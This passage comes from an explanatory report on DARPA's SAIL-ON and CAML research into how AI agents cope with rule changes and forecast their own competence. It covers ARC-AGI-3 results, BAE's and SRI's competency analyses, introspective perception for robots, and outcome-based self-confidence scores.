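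The evaluators and HYDRA's designers wrote this paper together. The designers chose by hand which parts of the model HYDRA could edit, and those parts closely match the novelties tested. The main program's firewall was supposed to prevent this kind of overlap, so these results are weaker evidence of how HYDRA would handle a real surprise than the program's independent evaluations are.

### How the lessons compare with the numbers

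Holder and colleagues concluded that an agent's performance after a change didn't depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. For example, the Monopoly agent of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues won most of its games even after some rule changes that it usually missed. Similarly, when the updraft grew stronger in *NovPhy* puzzles that needed a single force, human players who hadn't noticed did about as well as those who had, probably because a small correction to the angle was enough to recover.

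That was the only combination in which Gamage and colleagues found that people's success was independent of whether they noticed the novelty. In several others, players who took longer to notice the change also tended to solve fewer puzzles. People missed so few novelties that there is little data to compare, but the comparison suggests that noticing helps when the required correction is larger.

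Detecting a change also did not guarantee recovery from it. The evaluators told the learning agents in *NovPhy* about the change, so their detection was perfect, but the DQN that simply kept learning still solved only 19% of the puzzles. HYDRA detected the longer missile range every time but rarely destroyed the target afterward. Detection helps only if the agent can adapt its behavior to the change. It also uses time and computation, so Holder and colleagues advise balancing it against the task itself. Coltrane failed to do this when it spent its planning time on a harmless new wall.

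The program's leaders also found that the ability to characterize a novelty didn't significantly improve adaptation. When an advanced enemy jet appeared in the military simulation, for example, HYDRA wrongly concluded that the missile launcher's range had increased by one grid cell. It planned a route farther from the launcher, which happened to avoid the jet as well. In the simpler simulator, HYDRA destroyed the target in every battle after this change, though it lost aircraft in half of them. If the jet had patrolled somewhere else, the same mistake would not have protected HYDRA's aircraft.

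This lesson needs some qualification, because HYDRA and Coltrane adapt by finding a model that explains what they observed, so they need at least a rough explanation. The more exact account of the novelty that the evaluators asked for apparently added little, though Holder and colleagues give no figures on this. An accurate account could still matter a great deal to people working with the agent. A commander who reads that the missiles have a longer range would look for a better launcher and might never learn about the jet.

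Some agents did well because their method ignored the detail that had changed. Holder and colleagues call such an agent robust and count resilience, alongside adaptability, as a legitimate way to cope with change. The frozen DQN in *NovPhy* could not learn during the trial, but it solved 65% of the puzzles with oddly colored objects because color had little effect on its choice of shot. It solved 6% when there was a fan. This kind of resilience works only for changes that happen not to affect the agent's method, and the agent does not improve by encountering them.

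In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (2024), Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue for the more ambitious aim of making systems antifragile, like an immune system, which handles threats better after meeting some. SAIL-ON's trials could not measure that, because the evaluators reset the agents between trials.

Another lesson was that interactive tasks, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions, differ fundamentally from perceptual ones. The published results broadly fit this. HYDRA needed one to three repairs for each change in the simpler military simulator, while the video recognizers got worse over time even when given every label.

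But acting does not always produce the feedback an agent needs. In the military simulation, HYDRA could not tell from the physics of an explosion that a building was protected. It learned this from a news report that the simulator supplied after the battle, which served much the same purpose as a label. Similarly, a delivery robot that took a shortcut across a memorial garden would arrive early and get its usual reward, and it would learn that it had done something wrong only if somebody told it.

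Many SAIL-ON results are public, in a code repository and symposium papers, but the program's secrecy makes them hard to verify. Readers have to trust the evaluators' choice of tests when the agents faced hidden novelties. Where the novelties are fully described, as in HYDRA's own experiments, the agents' designers had often chosen them or prepared for them. NovPhy partly avoids this problem because its makers published the puzzles and a generator for new ones, but future designers can now prepare for its novelties too.

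### Learning unfamiliar rules in 2026

Since SAIL-ON ended in 2023, AI systems have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules. The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The game has no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

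Each game has at least six levels. According to *VISTA* (2026), the first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules the player has already discovered and add new objects or constraints. The designers left out language, numbers and cultural symbols so that outside knowledge would help as little as possible.

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a single level:

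level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here h is the baseline number of actions, taken from first-time human players, and a is the number the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. In a six-level game, an agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 29%.

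When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, and the best AI models scored below 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the 25 public games and 85.1% when run inside an agent framework from Nvidia, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that the newer model scored 62.7% on non-public games with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

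*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the adapted setup in November. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it decides to keep. The adapted setup preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories so that they still fit in its context. This matters because an agent that forgets what it has tried cannot learn a game's rules efficiently, however well it reasons. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning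 was retained.

Vision may also have held back earlier models. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games that keep the logic as close as possible to the originals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every level of all five without being told the rules, in a median of 24 steps compared with 23 for people. The result suggests that part of the difficulty lay in reading the grid, though five games are a small sample and some of the original puzzles depend on spatial reasoning that text can't reproduce.

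The new systems use some of the same methods as SAIL-ON's planning agents. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact world model made of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. In 22 of the 25 public games, Nvidia's agents saved executable code modeling the game. In one game, an agent checked this code against 20 recorded frames before continuing with a 42-action plan. People had to write HYDRA's model, but current AI systems can write their own for games of this kind.

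ARC-AGI-3 also handles secrecy differently, with 25 public games, 55 that the organizers use for their own evaluations and 55 for a competition. Reviewers can inspect real examples while most of the test stays hidden. The organizers had reason to be careful. In a test on an earlier ARC benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used that benchmark's number codes for colors, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. The organizers concluded that its training had probably included a good deal of ARC data.

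These scores don't show how well a model would handle an unannounced change in the middle of a task. A player of ARC-AGI-3 can tell from the first move that it doesn't know the rules, so it explores. A SAIL-ON agent has learned the normal game and has good reason to rely on it when the rules change. ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't measure whether an agent detects a change or raises false alarms. It is like sending the delivery robot to a city where it knows it needs a map, whereas a SAIL-ON trial is like rearranging the robot's own campus overnight so that its existing map is wrong.

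The high scores are still good evidence that current models could learn the altered rules of a game like SAIL-ON's once they started looking for them, but weaker evidence that a model would start looking in the middle of a long, routine job. A direct test would let a model practice a game until it plays well, then change one rule partway through a level without notice. The evaluators would count the moves the model wastes on its old plan, and also run games in which nothing changes to see how often it falsely reports a change.

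## How learning systems mapped the conditions of their own success

SAIL-ON's evaluators measured how an agent coped after a change, while CAML's teams wanted to estimate how well a system would do before a task began. The CAML teams' first approach was to study a system that had already finished training. Researchers run the system many times, record the conditions of each run, such as the light, the weather or the strength of an opponent, and sort its behavior into a few strategies. They then fit a simple model that links the conditions to the strategies and to success or failure. The system can then use this model to look up what it usually does in the conditions of its next task and how well that usually works.

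Charles River Analytics, which built a CAML system named ALPACA, trained an agent on slippery and normal surfaces. The agent learned to keep well clear of obstacles on slippery ground and to take the shortest path on normal ground. An operator who knows this can predict that the agent will take longer routes when the weather makes the ground slippery, without knowing anything about its neural network. In its call, as reproduced by StratML, DARPA asked for a record of both the conditions that users specify before training and those that the system discovers by analyzing what its behavior depends on.

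Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, tried the method on an 8-by-8 grid where an agent has to reach a goal and collect fuel pods on the way while an adversary chases it. They computed 132 features from the positions, such as the distance between the adversary and the goal. They also defined milestones, such as reaching a pod, and labeled every moment with the next milestone the agent reached, assuming that whatever it did before then was its strategy for getting there. They then trained a decision tree, an ordered series of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm picks to separate the cases. One of its rules is that an agent closer to the goal than to the pod nearest the goal will go straight to the goal.

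The tree predicted success or failure from the starting positions alone with 87% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was only 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a gap arises when one outcome is much more common than the other. For example, if the common outcome made up 84% of the episodes, a tree that recognized 97% of those and 35% of the rest would produce both figures. If the rare outcome were failure, which operators most need to know about, that tree would miss about two thirds of the failures.

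### Four measures

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) defines the four measures CAML used to score such systems. The examples below use the delivery robot.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | How well the system identifies the conditions that control its competence | Snow, darkness, crowds and wet leaves all delay the robot. A system that finds three of the four has a coverage of 75%. |
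| Correctness | Share of trials in which the system predicts the right strategy | The system predicts on 100 trips that the robot will avoid the stairs. The robot does so on 90, so correctness is 90%. |
| Fidelity | How closely performance matches the prediction | The system gives a 90% chance of arriving within 15 minutes, and nine trips in ten do. |
| Reliability | How often the agent meets the operator's requirements | The operator wants parcels delivered within 20 minutes, and the robot manages this on 97 trips out of 100. |

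Coverage, correctness and fidelity measure how well the system describes its competence, while reliability measures how well it performs its tasks. Reliability can improve if the operator uses the description to avoid giving the system tasks it would fail. Coverage is the hardest to measure outside a simulator, because the evaluator needs a complete list of the conditions that matter.

Planer and Sierchio compute fidelity with the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the system forecasts a 90% chance of on-time arrival for each of ten trips and nine arrive on time, the score is (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²)/10 = 0.09. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

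### BAE's simulated car

A team at BAE Systems, one of CAML's four prime contractors, applied the approach to a simulated self-driving car. A neural network estimates the distance to obstacles from a camera image, and the car must maneuver if an obstacle is within 8 meters. The team generated 80,000 images in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

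A network that outputs only a distance doesn't show its strategy in its output, so the team looked at its internal activity. Each image produces a pattern of activations, and the team treated similar patterns as the same strategy. If a pattern that has occurred only with sunny images appears for a dark one, the network is probably processing the image in the wrong way, and the system can detect this without knowing the true distance.

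To find the conditions, the team used a topic model, a statistical method developed for sorting text. In a newspaper archive, words like "striker" and "referee" tend to appear in the same articles, and so do "shares" and "profit". The model uses these patterns to identify a football topic and a finance topic, without anyone labeling the articles, and it describes an article about the sale of a football club as a mixture of both. The version BAE used, a hierarchical Dirichlet process, also works out how many topics there are. BAE applied it to images instead of articles and conditions instead of topics, so an image might be 60% "dark" and 40% "wet". The team also gave the topic model the network's strategies and errors during training. This made the conditions much more useful, because a topic model could otherwise easily group images by a feature that has no effect on the network's accuracy.

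Other models then predict the network's strategy and performance from the mixture of conditions. For example, the system can report that darkness may cause the network to misjudge the distance to an embankment ahead.

Planer and Sierchio report the following scores, with the coverage figure from the program's second year:

- Coverage was above 95%.
- Correctness was 90% when the system had to name the single strategy the network would use. It was 100% when the system predicted how often each strategy would occur, which is easier because the network's behavior varies even under the same conditions.
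- Fidelity was 80% for a high-level summary that covered only a few combinations of conditions, and 99% when the system used the conditions in full detail.

The system is meant to improve reliability, though no figure is reported. For example, an operator might require the network to detect 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny. The system estimates how likely the network is to misjudge a close obstacle as far enough away to keep driving, and suggests an alternative if the risk is too high.

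The gap between the two fidelity scores matters for CAML's purpose because an operator in a hurry would probably get the summary, which is less accurate. The gap may be larger than it looks. Planer and Sierchio do not explain how they turned the Brier score into a percentage, but the obvious way is to subtract it from 1. A system that always forecasts 50% would then score 75%, so the summary's 80% would be only slightly better than no information. A fidelity of 99% would mean that the conditions determine almost every outcome, which is more plausible in a simulator than on a road.

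BAE's developers scored their own system in simulation, on conditions they had chosen. The high coverage therefore shows that the system could recover conditions the developers had put into the images, which is much easier than discovering what affects a car on real roads. The team also measured the network's competence on its training images, where networks usually do better than on new ones, and the paper does not specify which images the final scores come from. The paper reports no test in which the team left out one condition, such as snow, and then checked the system's predictions for it.

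### SRI's "interestingness" analysis

BAE's team started from images and looked for the conditions that affected performance. Researchers at SRI International started from an agent's internal estimates, such as the reward it expects, and worked back to the conditions. They analyze agents along dimensions of "interestingness", or information that could help people understand what an agent can and cannot do. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) defines seven of these dimensions.

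| Dimension | What it measures | Delivery robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | The future reward the agent expects | Low when the battery is nearly empty far from the door |
| Confidence | How strongly the policy favors some actions over others | Low at a fork where both paths look equally good |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the value is rising or falling | Drops when a gate closes ahead |
| Incongruity | The gap between what the agent expected a step ago and what it got | Negative when a wheel slips on ground that looked dry |
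| Riskiness | How much depends on choosing the right action | High at the top of a staircase |
| Stochasticity | How much results vary when the agent repeats an action in the same situation | High at a busy crossing |
| Familiarity | How far several world models, trained on different samples of the agent's experience, agree on what comes next | Low on a path the robot has never taken |

At each step, every dimension gets a score, usually between −1 and 1. For an agent that chooses among n actions with probabilities p, confidence is

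C = 1 − 2H / log n, where H = −Σ p log p

H is the entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. With four equally likely actions, C is −1. If one action has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, C is about 0.76. C measures how strongly the agent favors some actions over others, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's choice is right.

The definition of value has a similar limit. SRI's toolkit rescales value so that the highest value in all the recorded runs becomes 1 and the lowest becomes −1. A score of 1 therefore means only that the agent expects more reward than at any other recorded moment, and that reward could still be very small.

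Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method on an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent commands a small force and has to destroy an enemy command center. It can gain tanks or attack aircraft by capturing buildings along the way. The aircraft are a big advantage because they can fly over obstacles and the defenders cannot shoot them down. In 1,000 games with random starting conditions, the agent won 36%, lost its whole force in 25% and ran out of time in the rest.

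The researchers then grouped the games using only the interestingness scores over time, without giving the algorithm the winner or the units that took part. Their method can stretch sequences to match, so two games can count as similar even if one runs more slowly. These four of the seven groups show the main differences.

| What happened | Value | Confidence | Riskiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
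| Marauders (infantry) captured tanks, then wandered around | −0.71 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Marines (infantry) attacked the command center if the way was clear, or died attacking another building | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Marines captured aircraft and used them to destroy the command center | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The same, but all the marines died (only 3 games) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The groups split first by the type of infantry the agent started with. Value was clearly negative in every group without aircraft. The agent's confidence was also low in the groups where it gained tanks, probably because it had never learned to use them well. An operator could not have learned any of this from a win rate of 36%.

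Confidence was a poor guide to success, however. It was almost as high in the group where marines often died as in the one where aircraft won the game. Riskiness added little because this agent's algorithm doesn't estimate the value of each action. The researchers instead measured riskiness as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions, which is close to a second measure of confidence. The clustering also didn't identify the conditions, so the researchers worked those out by examining the games in each group.

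They also looked for the causes of unusual moments, such as a sudden drop in the agent's confidence in its aircraft during one game. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it, helped trace the drop to a fight on the ground. The aircraft had turned away from the command center to help the infantry. The researchers suggest that a person could use such a finding to keep the infantry out of fights once the agent has aircraft.

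When Sequeira and Gervasio applied the toolkit to the video game Breakout, two of the five groups contained 70 and 63 recordings that were identical in score, length and lives left. The 70 all had a score of 359 and lasted 740 steps. These were apparently the same sequence repeated, so they provide about as much evidence as one recording. An agent that reports 70 successes in certain conditions should therefore also report how much those occasions differed.

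### Robots that predict errors in their own perception

The University of Texas at Austin worked with real robots, studying how they can build competency models of their perception algorithms (*New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning*). The resulting method, introspective perception, adds a second, usually smaller neural network that receives the same camera image as the main algorithm and predicts where that algorithm will make mistakes.

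The second network needs many examples of mistakes, and *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes two ways for a robot to collect them without human labels. In the first, if the robots in a fleet normally judge distance with two cameras, the researchers can give a few of them an expensive laser scanner and record where the cameras disagree with it. In the second, a robot checks its own earlier estimates. Once it has driven past a lamppost, it has seen the post from several angles and knows its position more accurately than at first sight, so it can work out how wrong its first estimate was.

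The researchers applied the second method to a program that tracks a robot's position by following visual features from one image to the next. Their version gives less weight to features that the second network predicts to be unreliable. They recorded more than 7 kilometers of drives around a campus, trained the second network on some of them and tested both versions on the rest. In the test drives, their version raised the average distance between tracking failures from 357 to 621 meters and reduced the position error from 9.2% to 5.9%. On KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings with few difficult scenes, the two versions had the same average position error.

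The network learned to rate glare, reflections, pedestrians and the robot's own moving shadow as unreliable, although nobody had listed these as problems. But in two simulated drives with fast turns, the new version lost track more often than the original because it had discarded unreliable features on the asphalt and the view changed too quickly for it to find replacements.

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) uses such predictions to choose routes. The robot has a map of places and connections, each with a travel time and a probability of failure. For example, if a corridor takes 3 minutes and getting stuck adds 10, a 5% chance of getting stuck gives an expected time of 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 3.5 minutes, which is shorter than a 6-minute detour. If the camera shows a glass wall and the predicted risk rises to 80%, the expected time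 becomes 11 minutes and the robot takes the detour.

The robot updates its risk estimate each time it uses a connection. The formula treats every pass as independent evidence, so a second prediction of 80% would raise the estimate in this example to 99.7%. That is overconfident if the robot has photographed the same glass wall twice.

The researchers compared this planner with one that only remembers where the robot has failed before.

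| Test | Tasks | Completed: predicts failures | Completed: remembers failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoor maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Whole floor of a building, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The samples are small, and the 73% figure is 8 of 11 tasks. But all three tests took place in environments where the robot had not trained. The planner that records failures had to fail at a spot before it could avoid that spot, while the other planner could recognize a similar hazard in a building it had never entered.

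The researchers also trained a classifier to predict navigation failures directly from camera images, without the network that predicts perception errors. This classifier did about as well as their full system in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one. Serious failures such as collisions are too rare to provide many training examples. Small perception errors are common, so they gave the full system a better basis for judging unfamiliar places.

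### Conditions missing from the record

As with DARPA's two self-driving cars, a success rate is only as reliable as the record behind it. If the delivery robot arrived on time on 18 of 30 trips in snow, its true success rate in snow could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. Conditions also occur together, and ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible combinations. The record may contain every condition many times but most combinations rarely or never.

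If a condition is missing from the record, the model will usually still produce a forecast. BAE's system might describe a foggy image as a mixture of conditions it knows, perhaps mostly dusk with some snow, and predict performance for that mixture. The operator could not tell from the forecast that the record contained no fog, so the system needs a separate check for unfamiliar conditions. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* describes a first release of the software with a basic ability to detect environments a system has not trained for. Planer and Sierchio also mention comparing new inputs with the training data but give no detection rate, and such detectors are often unreliable for images.

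SRI's familiarity score serves the same purpose, but it requires several world models, and only one of SRI's three test agents, which controlled a hopping robot, had them. That agent scored close to the maximum, as one would expect in the environment it had trained in. The experiment did not test whether the score would fall in an unfamiliar environment.

The most direct evidence comes from the University of Texas at Austin, where Rabiee and Biswas trained their error predictor in a simulated city, then tested it there and in a simulated residential neighborhood it had not seen. Its recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 87% in the city and 82% in the neighborhood. These figures seem to average failures and non-failures, since methods that predicted almost no failures scored 50%. Averaging the forecasts of three such predictors raised recall in the neighborhood only to 83%.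 The drop between the two settings is small, but both came from the same simulator, so the change was mild.

In the route-planning study, the system correctly predicted more than 70% of navigation failures in an unseen simulated city. Rabiee and colleagues report that most of its errors involved hazards that looked very different from its training examples. Its forecasts are therefore least accurate for the kind of surprise SAIL-ON was designed to study.

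Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge that the error predictor, like any machine learning model, can fail on unfamiliar inputs. They propose continuing to collect data wherever the robots work, since nobody has to label it. They add that engineers must retrain the predictor whenever they update the perception algorithm, because the algorithm's mistakes may change. A fleet could learn about fog this way if its reference sensors worked there, but laser scanners often perform poorly in fog. The first robots to drive in fog would still have to rely on predictions learned in other conditions.

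## How a machine forecasts its success and reports it to an operator

A forecast based on past performance needs earlier attempts under similar conditions, and a delivery robot on its first trip across an unfamiliar campus has none. If the robot has a world model, it can simulate the trip hundreds of times, compare the results with a standard its operator has set, and report how far they exceed or fall short of it.

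Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder developed this method, which they call outcome assessment. CAML supported some of their research on self-assessment, according to Draper, an engineering laboratory that collaborated with them. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with an autonomous truck that delivers doughnuts. A motorcycle gang roams the roads and steals the doughnuts if it meets the truck. Before each trip, a supervisor who doesn't know how the truck's software works decides whether to send it or cancel.

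The truck plans its trip as a Markov decision process. The state consists of the truck's position and the gang's, and the actions are turning, driving on or staying put. In the basic version, the truck earns 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for every step on the road.

### From simulated trips to a confidence score

The truck's planner already calculates an expected total reward, but that number would not help the supervisor much. It is an average, so a trip that always earns 200 looks the same as one that earns 1,000 half the time and loses 600 the other half. The rewards are also arbitrary. Designers adjust them until the truck behaves sensibly, and multiplying them all by ten would change the expected total without changing how the truck drives.

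Outcome assessment therefore keeps the whole range of results and measures it against a standard from outside the planner:

1. The truck works out a policy for the map.
2. It simulates the trip many times with this policy, while the world model's probabilities determine how the gang moves.
3. It records the total reward z of each simulated trip.
4. It compares each z with z*, the lowest result the supervisor would accept.

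Two averages over all the simulated trips summarize the comparison. U is the average surplus above the standard, counting trips that miss it as zero. L is the average shortfall below it, counting trips that meet it as zero. The confidence score is

I_O = (U − L) / (U + L)

It runs from −1, when every simulated trip misses the standard, to 1, when every trip exceeds it.

Suppose the supervisor sets z* = 0. The truck then has to arrive within ten steps, because ten steps use up the 1,000 points for arriving. In 1,000 simulated trips, the truck arrives after four steps in 600 and meets the gang after three steps in the other 400. A successful trip earns 1,000 − 400 = 600 points, and a failed one loses 1,000 + 300 = 1,300. So U = 0.6 × 600 = 360, L = 0.4 × 1,300 = 520, and I_O = −160/880 = −0.18. The truck succeeds more often than not, but its confidence is slightly negative because each failure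 loses so many points. If the supervisor set z* = −500, accepting a loss of up to 500 points, the same simulations would give 0.35, so anyone reading the score needs to know z* to interpret it.

Israelsen and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trips on each of three maps, always with the best possible policy. On one map the truck could not reach its destination without meeting the gang, and the score showed no chance of success. On another it had a few ways to escape but still scored poorly. On the third it had several routes and scored well. Since the policy was optimal each time, a low score meant the task was hard, not that the truck had planned badly.

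Two trips can get the same score even if a supervisor would probably treat them very differently. For example, a trip with a 99% chance of gaining 10 points and a 1% chance of losing 495 scores 0.33, and so does one with an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10. Israelsen and colleagues suggest assessing several outcomes separately, such as delivery time and the risk of capture, or recalculating the score for a range of standards. If a task can only succeed or fail, the system can ignore the size of each surplus and shortfall and compare the probabilities of success and failure.

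### Four more reasons to doubt a forecast

Outcome assessment takes the truck's policy and world model as given. The group's full framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, adds four other factors.

| Factor | Question | What would lower the truck's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome assessment | Do the likely results meet the operator's standard? | A tighter deadline, or an extra stop far from the destination |
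| Solver quality | Is the planner good enough for this task? | Less computing time for planning |
| Model quality | Does the world model match reality? | A cruder model of how the truck and the gang move |
| User intent | Has the system understood what the user wants? | Instructions that pass through an unreliable language interpreter |
| Past experience | How have earlier attempts at similar tasks gone? | Failures on the same roads |

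The 2024 paper fully develops outcome assessment and solver quality. Other work by the group provides a measure of model quality, but there is still no settled way to calculate user intent or past experience.

Solver quality matters because the truck rarely has time to find the best policy. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, the method Coltrane used to choose its Monopoly moves, and looks only a limited number of steps ahead. Because the best policy is usually unknown, Israelsen and colleagues compare the truck's planner with a "trusted" planner that uses more computing power than the truck has on board. They ran the trusted planner on 341 random road networks and trained neural networks to predict the average and spread of its rewards from the features of a map. On a new map, the truck simulates its own planner and compares the results with this prediction.

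Let μ be the average reward and σ its standard deviation, with T for the trusted planner and C for the truck's own. If both sets of rewards roughly follow bell curves, the Hellinger distance H measures how little they overlap:

H² = 1 − √(2σ_T σ_C / (σ_T² + σ_C²)) × exp(−(μ_T − μ_C)² / (4(σ_T² + σ_C²)))

H is 0 for identical curves and approaches 1 when they barely overlap. It can exaggerate small differences. Two narrow curves centered on 1 and 2 hardly overlap, but the gap between them is trivial if rewards on other maps range from −1,000 to 1,000. The researchers therefore scale H by the gap between the averages relative to r, the range of rewards in the training data:

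M = ±√(|μ_C − μ_T| / r) × H

I_S = 2 / (1 + exp(−5M))

M is positive if the truck's planner has the higher average and negative if it has the lower one. (The paper prints the opposite sign and divides M by 5, but neither fits its description of how the score behaves.) A score of 1 means the truck's planner is as good as the trusted one, a score near 0 means it is much worse, and a score near 2 means it is much better.

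For example, the trusted planner might average 400 points with a standard deviation of 300, and the truck's planner 100 points with a standard deviation of 400. With r = 4,000, H is 0.32, M is −0.09 and I_S is 0.78, so the truck's planner is noticeably worse.

The experiments show why a system needs to check this for each map. On a network of 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about as well as a trusted planner that looked 9 steps ahead. On a network of 45 intersections, where the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, planners that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead did very badly. A truck that did well on the small map could therefore do badly on the large one. Oddly, a planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83 on the large map. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that planners that looked a moderate distance ahead detected enough danger to hesitate and lost points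 as a result, while the one-step planner kept moving.

Solver quality also helps the supervisor interpret a poor forecast. When the researchers stopped a planner too early on the easiest of their three maps, every simulated trip lost points and outcome assessment fell to −1. The forecast was right, but outcome assessment alone would not have shown that the supervisor should give the planner more time instead of canceling the trip.

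### Scoring the forecaster

All the simulated trips come from the system's own model of the task, so any error in that model carries over into the confidence score. Israelsen and colleagues compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice. The only real check is to compare many forecasts with what happened, which CAML did and called fidelity.

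The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, suits this purpose because a forecaster cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of success is p and the system forecasts q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The system controls only the first term, which is zero when the system forecasts the true chance of success. Lower scores are better. If the truck succeeds on 60% of its trips, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, and a forecast of 95% has an expected score of 0.36.

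The second term depends on the task. A truck that succeeds on 5% of its trips and forecasts 5% gets a Brier score of about 0.05, which is far better than the score of the truck that usually arrives and forecasts its chances accurately. So the Brier score measures how well a system predicts its performance, and the supervisor needs a separate figure for the performance itself.

### Noticing that a forecast is out of date

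A forecast made before a trip can become wrong on the way, for example when debris blocks a road. The robot could repeat the whole assessment every few seconds, but that takes a lot of computing. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) introduces a method that needs less. The robot stores the predictions from its simulations, compares them with what it observes as it travels, and repeats the full assessment only when an observation is too surprising.

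The surprise index is the total probability of all the results that the model considered less likely than the one that occurred. For example, if the model predicts how many craters the robot will see at a certain point, the index is the total probability of all the counts it considered less likely than the actual count. The index runs from 0 for a great surprise to 1 for no surprise, and the robot reassesses when the index falls below 0.05.

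| Craters in view | Predicted probability | Surprise index | Reassess? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45% | 0.55 | No |
| 1 | 30% | 0.25 | No |
| 2 | 17% | 0.08 | No |
| 3 | 6% | 0.02 | Yes |
| 4 | 2% | 0 | Yes |

If the robot sees three craters, the only less likely outcome was seeing four, so the index is 0.02 and the robot simulates the rest of its trip again. If it monitors several quantities, it uses the lowest index.

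The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that had to deliver supplies to one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and dust zones made its movements erratic. It could see ten squares in every direction. The team compared three versions of the robot, running 100 deliveries with each in every setting. One version chose its destination at random. The other two headed for the place where their confidence was highest, but one assessed its chances only before setting out, while the other also reassessed them when something unexpected happened.

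When the map stayed accurate, both versions that assessed their chances made significantly more deliveries than the random one and did equally well. When the researchers moved the obstacles at the tenth step without updating the robot's map, the version that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than either of the others. In a separate test, the researchers added obstacles during the trip and later removed them, or did the reverse. The robot's confidence fell when obstacles were added and rose when they were removed. The rises would also be useful to an operator, because a robot that is doing better than expected needs less supervision.

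This was a fairly easy test of adaptation because the robot's world model was a copy of the simulator that lacked only the obstacles' new positions. The robot could see the obstacles as it approached and add them to its map, so each reassessment used a nearly perfect model.

### The follow-up on a real robot

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a January 2024 follow-up by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, used both a simulated robot and a real one, a small wheeled vehicle. The robot had to drive along a fixed route and stop if anything blocked it. In each of three conditions, the researchers ran 20 trips in simulation and 20 in the laboratory, and averaged the surprise index over each trip. In the laboratory, they used sandbags as the rough ground and a cardboard box as the obstacle.

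| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rough ground that the model included | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Obstacle missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index fell whenever the model was wrong, though less sharply on the real robot. The high values in the first row also suggest that the model's predictions were too wide. When a model predicts the right amount of variation, surprising and unsurprising results balance out, and the index averages about 0.5. The team had widened the predictions so that the robot wouldn't become overconfident, which prevents false alarms but delays real ones. With the team's minimum spread and a threshold of 0.1, the robot would have to be more than 1.6 meters from its predicted position before it reassessed, in a test area 10 meters long.

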